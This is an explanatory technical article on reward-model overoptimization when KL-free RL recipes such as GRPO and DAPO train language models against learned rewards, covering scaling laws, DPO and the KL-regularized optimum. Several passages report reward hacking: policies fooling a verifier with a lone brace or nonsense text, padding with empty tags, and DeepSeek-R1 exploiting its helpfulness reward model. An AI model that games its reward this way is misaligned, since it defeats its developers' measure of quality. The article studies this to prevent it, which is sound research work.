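# Reward-model overoptimization when KL-free reasoning recipes add learned rewards

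## What is a KL-free reasoning recipe, and why was it tied to verifiable rewards?

Reward-model overoptimization occurs when reinforcement learning keeps raising the score a language model is trained to maximize while the quality of its answers falls. This happens because the score, most often the output of another neural network, measures quality imperfectly, and training drifts toward answers that score higher than they should. The standard safeguard has been the KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself.

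A KL-free reasoning recipe is a training procedure that leaves out the KL penalty. Such recipes became common in 2025, when many groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a pretrained model that learned long step-by-step reasoning through reinforcement learning. Their developers worked mostly on mathematics and programming, where a short program can check an answer, and some argued that the penalty was unnecessary without a neural network grader to protect. Developers now also use these recipes to train models for chat, writing, medicine and other work that a short program can't check.

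### Policy, reference model and reward

A language model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. We write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Training repeatedly samples responses from the policy, gives each one a numerical grade (the *reward*), and adjusts the weights to make responses with high grades more probable.

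The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a copy of the policy that training leaves untouched. It is most often the instruction-tuned model, though an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint can also serve, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, measures how far the policy has moved from it:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

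KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy puts probability on responses that are improbable under the reference model. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the trainer samples some from the policy and averages the difference in their log-probability under the two models.

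Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind most chat models, maximizes the expected reward minus a charge for this distance:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the KL term penalizes drift from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the term two roles. Its statistical role is to keep the policy's responses close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. Its optimization role is to make policy updates more cautious by penalizing every departure from the reference model. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty, but the distance can still be plotted if the reference model is kept loaded.

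### The GRPO objective

Many of the recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced the method as a cheaper form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. For each prompt $q$ it samples a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ and compares them with one another. Its objective is

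$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{G\,T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

where $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$.

The advantage $\hat{A}_i$ determines the direction and strength of the update for response $i$. It is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose only one of four responses in a group is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of the correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to learning from the reward.

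The advantages depend only on the relative differences between rewards. If a reward model scored the same four responses 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70, the advantages would again be 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO would then update the policy as strongly for a 0.01 difference in a reward model's score as for the difference between right and wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the policy solves nearly always or almost never, which is why Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They also object to the factor $1/T_i$, which weakens the penalty on a wrong answer as the answer gets longer. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both.

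The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that generated the responses. Clipping acts on this ratio. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token's contribution to the objective stops increasing once the token has become 20% more probable, if its advantage is positive, or 20% less probable, if its advantage is negative.

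The last term is the KL penalty, which *DeepSeekMath* estimates token by token. If $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, the estimate is $u - \log u - 1$, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 has $u = 0.2$ and an estimate of 0.81. At $\beta = 0.04$, the value in the original experiments, this lowers the objective by about 0.03.

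Those experiments used a learned reward model, although the subject was school and competition mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* describes a KL penalty as the standard way, in PPO, "to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model". The original GRPO kept the penalty but moved it from the reward into the loss. The paper also notes that an old reward model may become inadequate for supervising the policy as the policy changes. Its iterative version of GRPO therefore retrains the reward model on new samples and resets the reference model to the current policy.

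### What clipping leaves free

A KL-free recipe usually keeps the clipping, but clipping is not a substitute for the KL penalty. The penalty compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which ordinarily stays fixed, while clipping compares it with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is updated each time the trainer samples a new batch. Small changes can therefore add up across batches. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises by the full 20% between one batch and the next, it passes 0.95 after 25 batches without ever leaving the allowed range.

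Even within one step, the limit is loose for common tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dominant token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is about 0.81, inside the range at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, although almost a fifth of the probability at that position has moved to other tokens. A rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, far outside the range, although little probability has moved.

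The clip is often almost inactive. In the RLHF runs of *Back to Basics* (2024), it affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and training went slightly better without it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of training with noisy rewards, also finds that if the steps are small enough, the ratio stays near one and the clip stays inactive, so it doesn't affect the overall course of training. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open reproduction of R1-Zero-style training that uses PPO, is an extreme case. It makes exactly one policy update per batch of responses. The current and old policies are the same at that update, so the clip has no effect, and the recipe has no KL penalty either.

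In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert shows his students a public example of total drift in such a run. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO and $\beta = 0$ on a verifiable reward for about a million episodes. Its reward climbed, and its KL distance from the reference model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this a healthy shape, and it probably is when a program computes the reward.

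### How much of the grading a network does

Rewards differ in how much they rely on a neural network's judgment. A *verifiable reward* is computed by a fixed rule and doesn't rely on it at all. A *learned reward* comes from a network, such as a *reward model* (trained on preference data to give responses numerical scores) or an *LLM judge* (a language model prompted or further trained to grade responses). The table lists rewards from least to most reliant on a network's judgment.

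| Reward | What the network decides | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| Rule check | Nothing; a program compares the answer with a known one or runs tests | Mathematics with a numerical answer, code |
| Judge with a reference answer | Whether the response agrees with the known answer | Questions with free-form answers |
| Rubric graded by a judge | Whether the response meets each of several weighted criteria | Advice, reports, medical questions |
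| Reward model or judge with no reference | How good the response is | Chat, creative writing |

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a system with three of these levels. The system uses rules wherever possible because, according to the report, they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". When the correct answer is free-form, a reward model checks whether the response matches it. For creative writing and other questions with no definite answer, the same reward model receives only the question and the response.

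A rule check can be elaborate without involving judgment. In *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning models, a response earns 0.1 for following the required format and 0.9 more for being correct. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answer, normalizes it and compares it with the known solution. For code, the system runs 20 tests, each limited to four seconds and 300 megabytes of memory.

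Such a check works only for a narrow range of tasks. Mistral's team began with about 699,000 mathematics problems and kept 501,000 after removing those that were incomplete or hard to verify, including proofs. Hu and colleagues also excluded proofs, along with multiple-choice questions. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was an integer. These methods don't help with essays or conversations, which is why recipes that include open-ended tasks appear lower in the table.

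A learned judge can be exploited even when it has the correct answer and only needs to compare the response with it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a training run in which the policy learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier of this type by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of meaningless text. Accuracy on the evaluation set fell and training eventually collapsed. With a rubric, people or a model fix the criteria in advance, which narrows each question the judge has to answer, but a neural network still assigns every score.

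Rule-based rewards also have loopholes. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a policy that had to put its thinking between two tags sometimes left the space between them empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses just contained more empty tags. Hu and colleagues concluded that elaborate reward functions can encourage such behavior, and they gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the known answer and 0 for anything else. They write that this design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking" (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend). That claim is too strong for rules in general, but an exact match with a known answer leaves much less to exploit than a neural network's score.

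### The reasons for setting β to zero

*DAPO* changes GRPO in several ways. It raises the upper clipping bound to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2, discards prompts on which all responses are right or all are wrong, weights all tokens equally, and softens the penalty for overlong responses. It also removes the KL term, which *DAPO* briefly explains by saying that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without taking it far from where it began. *DAPO* argues that this restriction is unnecessary for a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning, since such a model can end up far from its starting point. Because reward models usually suffer from reward hacking, *DAPO* bases the reward on the correctness of the final answer instead, giving 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong.

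*DAPO* does not connect these two decisions or isolate the effect of removing the penalty. The table that tracks the recipe's improvement from 30 to 50 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, lists the other changes but not this one.

Liu and colleagues connect dropping the KL penalty to verifiable rewards. In RLHF, they write, the reward model learns from data that the reference policy produced, so the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate. Reasoning models usually train against rule-based verifiers instead, "eliminating the concerns of distributional shift", so the KL term can be removed. The argument is sound on distributional shift. A program that compares two numbers has no training distribution, so it stays equally reliable throughout training, however strange the text around the answer becomes. The program could still contain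 a loophole, but keeping the policy near the reference model would not fix it.

They add that removing the term saves the memory and computation the reference model uses. At two bytes per weight, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64 gigabytes, and every response has to pass through it once. *Magistral* drops the penalty largely for this reason. It reports that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty, and concludes that the effect is too small to justify keeping a reference copy.

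Liu and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues for the claim that performance may also improve without the KL term. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the KL term in the loss, with it subtracted from the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, and its responses grew the most in length. They also see having one less coefficient to tune as an advantage. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, describes a similar experiment by the developers of Skywork-OR1. With the KL term in place, the distance from the reference model soon shrank toward zero and the AIME 2024 score stopped improving. This is in tension with Mistral's experience, where the policy diverged despite the penalty. The strength of the penalty and the starting model probably matter a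 good deal, and neither account establishes how close a typical $\beta$ keeps a policy to the reference model.

Some evidence favors keeping the KL penalty even when answers can be checked. In the visual-spatial experiments, training without the penalty collapsed easily, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *APO* (2025), which studies models that reason about images as well as text, found that the run without the penalty did better at most steps but then deteriorated, which the paper attributes to forgetting. The run with the penalty also did better on general benchmarks throughout. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trains a trillion-parameter model directly from its pretrained state, keeps a KL penalty in its first stage for stability. Unstable training and lost knowledge would arise even with a perfectly accurate reward, so these problems are separate from overoptimization.

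### What happens to the reasons when the reward is learned

Liu and colleagues' argument about distributional shift supports dropping the KL penalty only when a rule gives the reward. If a reward model gives it instead, their reasoning favors keeping the penalty, because the policy can again leave the region where the reward model is accurate.

*DAPO*'s argument about distance has no such condition. It would apply equally to a policy that learns from an LLM judge, but it only supports letting training move far from the starting point, not the assumption that the judge's grades stay accurate there. If a judge becomes less reliable on unfamiliar text, a recipe that needs to move the policy far is more exposed to that problem than ordinary RLHF. The memory saving is also the same under any reward and has no bearing on accuracy. If the policy drifts far even with the penalty in place, as Mistral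 observed, then restoring the penalty at its usual strength may protect a learned reward less than the RLHF account suggests.

Everyday software largely omits the condition. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for the open-source library TRL gives $\beta = 0$ as the default, citing *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *DAPO* and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* to explain that the KL term is "not essential for training with GRPO". The same setting accepts either a function for checking answers or the name of a reward model. Someone who replaces the function with a reward model and changes nothing else trains against a learned reward with no KL penalty. They also can't see the drift in the logs, because the library records the KL distance only when $\beta$ is above zero. The library makes one update per batch by default, and Hugging Face notes that the clipped objective then reduces to the unclipped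 one.

Reasoning models do exploit learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy hacked the helpfulness reward model, and that performance on complex reasoning tasks could suffer as a result. The reward model may have been reliable only near the reference model, in which case a KL penalty would have helped, or it may have had flaws that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference model. When a learned reward model replaces a rule-based grader, how much of the damage comes from the missing KL penalty, and how much would happen even with one?

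## What do the classic overoptimization curves show, and what part did the KL penalty play in them?

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first plotted the curve with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used PPO to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, with a reward model trained on human comparisons. They varied the KL penalty coefficient, so that some policies stayed near the reference model and others moved far from it. Paid labelers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the reward model still predicted improvement, and eventually its scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

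The strength of the penalty determined how far each policy moved from its starting point, so the result has two possible explanations. A weak penalty may itself do harm, or moving far may do harm regardless of how the policy gets there. An experiment two years later, which produced the field's standard curves, distinguished between these explanations.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring an overoptimization curve precisely takes far more human labels than most groups can pay for. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project on instruction-following models. They treated this *gold* model's score as the true quality of a response. They then trained *proxy* reward models to imitate it, and policy training used only a proxy's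 score.

The experiment had four steps:

1. A policy wrote pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which a tenth served for validation.
2. The researchers trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels.
3. They optimized a policy, usually one of 1.2 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations, against one proxy at a time.
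4. They scored the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model, and plotted the two scores against the KL distance from the initial policy.

They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

For step 3 they used two methods, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL distance is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000.

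The clean overoptimization curves appear only in averages over many questions, and results on a single question are noisy. One of the paper's examples applies best-of-$n$ to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picks "A sponge", which has a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it picks an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which has a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples it picks a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 is higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, since most people would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

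### The two fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward follows one formula for best-of-$n$ and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data: $\alpha$ governs the early gain, and $\beta$ how strongly the curve bends downward. The literature also uses $\beta$ for the KL penalty coefficient, which is a different quantity.

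The square root comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where reward rose roughly linearly with $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. The paper explains that KL distance is at its minimum of zero when the policy equals the initial policy, so a small change in the policy increases it in proportion to the square of the change. Reward is not generally at a maximum there, so it changes in direct proportion to the change in the policy. Reward should therefore grow as the square root of the KL distance, as long as the change stays small.

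Both formulas are empirical. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to about 6 nats, then found that it held up to 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has a flaw: its slope is infinite at $d = 0$. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes this, but that version extrapolated much worse.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone at twice that value. For reinforcement learning,

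$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1$$

and the gold reward at the peak is $\beta d$. It returns to zero where $\log d = \alpha/\beta$. That value of $d$ is always $e$ times the value at the peak, so the KL distance is about 7.4 times as large.

For example, with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gain peaks at $\log d = 1.5$, or a KL distance of about 20 nats, and falls to zero at about 148 nats.

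| KL distance (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

Most of the gain comes within the first few nats. The curve is flat near its peak, so a policy that overshoots the peak by a factor of two loses little. The loss becomes serious only far beyond the peak, where the proxy score is still climbing. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, though it too seemed to grow roughly linearly with $d$ in the long run.

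Without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew about as the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ was roughly proportional to the number of steps. The same curve therefore also describes how a run changes over training. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would return to its starting level at about step 2,700.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more resistant to overoptimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, approximately with the logarithm of its parameter count. The early gain was therefore much the same for small and large proxies, but it lasted longer with large ones. Small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. In the illustration, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

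More comparison data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, though the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with proxy size. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference.

Increasing the policy's size did not make it exploit the proxy faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at nearly the same KL distance, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the trends may break down for stronger ones. This makes it the least safe of the findings to apply to today's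 reasoning models, which are far stronger.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL distance than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a lot. For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A KL distance that is safe for PPO may not be safe for GRPO.

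Gao and colleagues also interpret the two constants. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing high-scoring responses then partly means choosing favorable noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score does, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. This kind of error slows the gain but can never reverse it, so they link it to $\alpha$. The fall in gold score needs another cause. They expect this to be mainly the proxy's failure on responses unlike its training data, and they attribute most of $\beta$ to it. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, and the proxy may go on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

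If the fall does come from unfamiliar responses, retraining the proxy on fresh samples should delay it. Suppose the policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new proxy for each, and suppose that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The gold reward becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k)$$

which is higher by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. This is a rationale for the retraining in the iterative version of GRPO. The assumptions carry much of the weight, however. Taken literally, the formula lets four stages reach four times the peak gold reward of one, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of stages.

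### Nearly every run was KL-free

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all but one group of their reinforcement learning runs. The rise and fall described above therefore came from KL-free training against a learned reward, three years before reasoning recipes made that setting common.

The exception was a group of experiments that tested the KL penalty itself. Gao and colleagues varied only the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL distance, the gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient, so a penalized policy followed the same gold-reward curve as an unpenalized one but stopped earlier on it. They compare the effect to early stopping.

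With the KL penalty, the proxy score was higher at the same KL distance, but the gold score was not. This widened the gap between the two scores, which is why the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a work on the risks of predictive AI models, adds that the higher proxy score means the penalty did produce a different policy, even if the gold score doesn't reflect the difference. It also points out that stopping a run at a chosen KL distance is itself an implicit form of KL regularization. The ablation is therefore evidence against needing the penalty term, but it doesn't show that a large KL distance is harmless.

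The KL penalty seems to help when runs are compared after the same number of steps, but not when they are compared at the same KL distance. In the illustrative table, an unpenalized policy that has drifted to 100 nats has a gold reward of 0.79, while a penalized policy that settled at 20 nats has 1.79. The penalty appears to add a full point if these policies are compared after the same number of steps, but at 20 nats both have the same gold reward. A developer can therefore match the penalized run by stopping the KL-free run at the right moment, but knowing when to stop requires tracking the KL distance and measuring quality with something other than the proxy. Choosing a good penalty coefficient requires the same information.

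Gao and colleagues caution that they had seen some evidence that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and that they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also point out that their runs still had some restraint, because PPO's limit on each update indirectly slows the drift from the initial policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they write that they do not know why. Newer recipes that make only one update per batch lack this restraint as well.

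Anthropic's 2022 experiments also came close to KL-free training. The penalty coefficient was 0.001 and the KL distance typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the reward by less than 0.1. On the scale of Anthropic's preference model (its name for a reward model), a difference of 0.1 means that the higher-scoring response should be preferred 52.5% of the time. The researchers wrote that such a penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Overoptimization still occurred. The researchers split their comparison data in half, trained one preference model on each half, and optimized policies against the first. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model scored the policy lower than the first did. As in Gao and colleagues' work, larger preference models were more robust.

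Later experiments with open models support parts of this account. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the setup with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and made a quarter of the preference labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. With a single proxy, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 eliminated overoptimization but significantly reduced final performance. This would be expected if a strong penalty stops the policy well before the peak.

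*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares KL penalties of several strengths and finds that, with these penalties, the gold reward keeps rising only while the policy stays close to the initial policy. The paper's own method, which estimates where the reward model is reliable and keeps the policy there, avoided overoptimization at greater KL distances. The gold reward therefore depends on more than KL distance. Distance alone determined it in Gao and colleagues' ablation, but those runs differed only in the strength of the penalty. A policy that moves in a different direction can go equally far and earn a higher gold reward.

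### Methods with the penalty built in

A similar curve appears in methods that have no separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It starts from the fact that the policy maximizing reward minus a KL penalty has a known form. Each response's probability is its probability under the reference model times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is once more the penalty coefficient. Solving for the reward shows that any policy implies one, namely $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO therefore trains the policy directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, with the loss

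$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reference model is part of the loss, and $\beta$ can't be zero, since the loss would then be constant.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and each model's win rate replaced the gold reward.

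For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. Many runs with a weak constraint peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference model and overoptimized less, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. The smallest model drifted farthest and began to decline almost at once. These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' finding on policy size, because in DPO the policy also acts as the reward model. A bigger policy is therefore also a bigger proxy, and bigger proxies did better in their 2022 experiments too.

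Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. But a quadratic in $d$, the square root of that distance, fitted about as well as the formula, and this is the shape of the best-of-$n$ curve. The fits therefore support the rise and fall in win rate more strongly than they support the formula's logarithm.

Rafailov and colleagues also explain how such a method can go wrong even though it never queries a reward model on new text. Preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many policies fit them equally well. Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory comparisons, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. Any policy that gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability minimizes the loss. It can give each a probability of one half, or put all the probability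 on $y_3$, about which the data contain no information.

These runs support a conclusion about the KL penalty close to that of the 2022 ablation. All of them had the penalty built into their loss, yet overoptimization was common, and the coefficient mostly determined how far along the curve a run went. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), which proposes a corrected form of DPO, likewise describes the penalty's effect in its method as similar to early stopping. A weak penalty can even be the best choice when a run ends before the peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), where LLM judges supplied the preferences for an online version of DPO, the smallest of five coefficients gave the highest gold rating.

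### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL distance the policy may use.

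They derive this from a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, only a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant. Any policy then satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The first limit holds because a policy that stays within $K$ nats of a starting policy independent of the rewards can make good responses only a limited amount more likely. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant, and the data contain no information about the others. The best of $N$ normally distributed values lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average, so the ceiling rises very slowly with more data.

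The experiments followed the 2022 design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses from a 4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers looked for the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. With the smallest proxy and best-of-$n$, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern also held, with a looser fit, for noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

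Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL distance a policy may use should grow in step with $\log(pM)$. Slower growth wastes some of the data, and faster growth risks overoptimization. This gives a rate of growth but not a number of nats, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The bound is also only a ceiling, which flattens out when the data run short and doesn't predict how steeply the gold reward will fall if optimization continues.

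Besides best-of-$n$, Aouad and colleagues tested exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 existing responses using the same formula that DPO starts from, and so imitates the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. Both methods showed the same scaling. The researchers did not train a policy in any of these experiments and leave that to future work. A policy in training can arrive at responses that no sample from its starting point would contain.

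## In theory, how far can a KL penalty protect against an exploitable reward?

The fitted curves relate quality to KL distance, but they don't predict where a run with a given penalty will settle. A short calculation can predict this, at least for an idealized policy that can give any response any probability and that trains until it can't improve further.

### The reweighted optimum

For a fixed prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$. The optimal policy is the set of probabilities $\pi(y)$, summing to one, that maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance.

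*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint on the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

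where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum is the reference distribution reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, the formula on which DPO is built. It is much older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through work on control theory in 2005 and 2007 and notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution.

For any two responses, $Z$ cancels, leaving the odds of one against the other:

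$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

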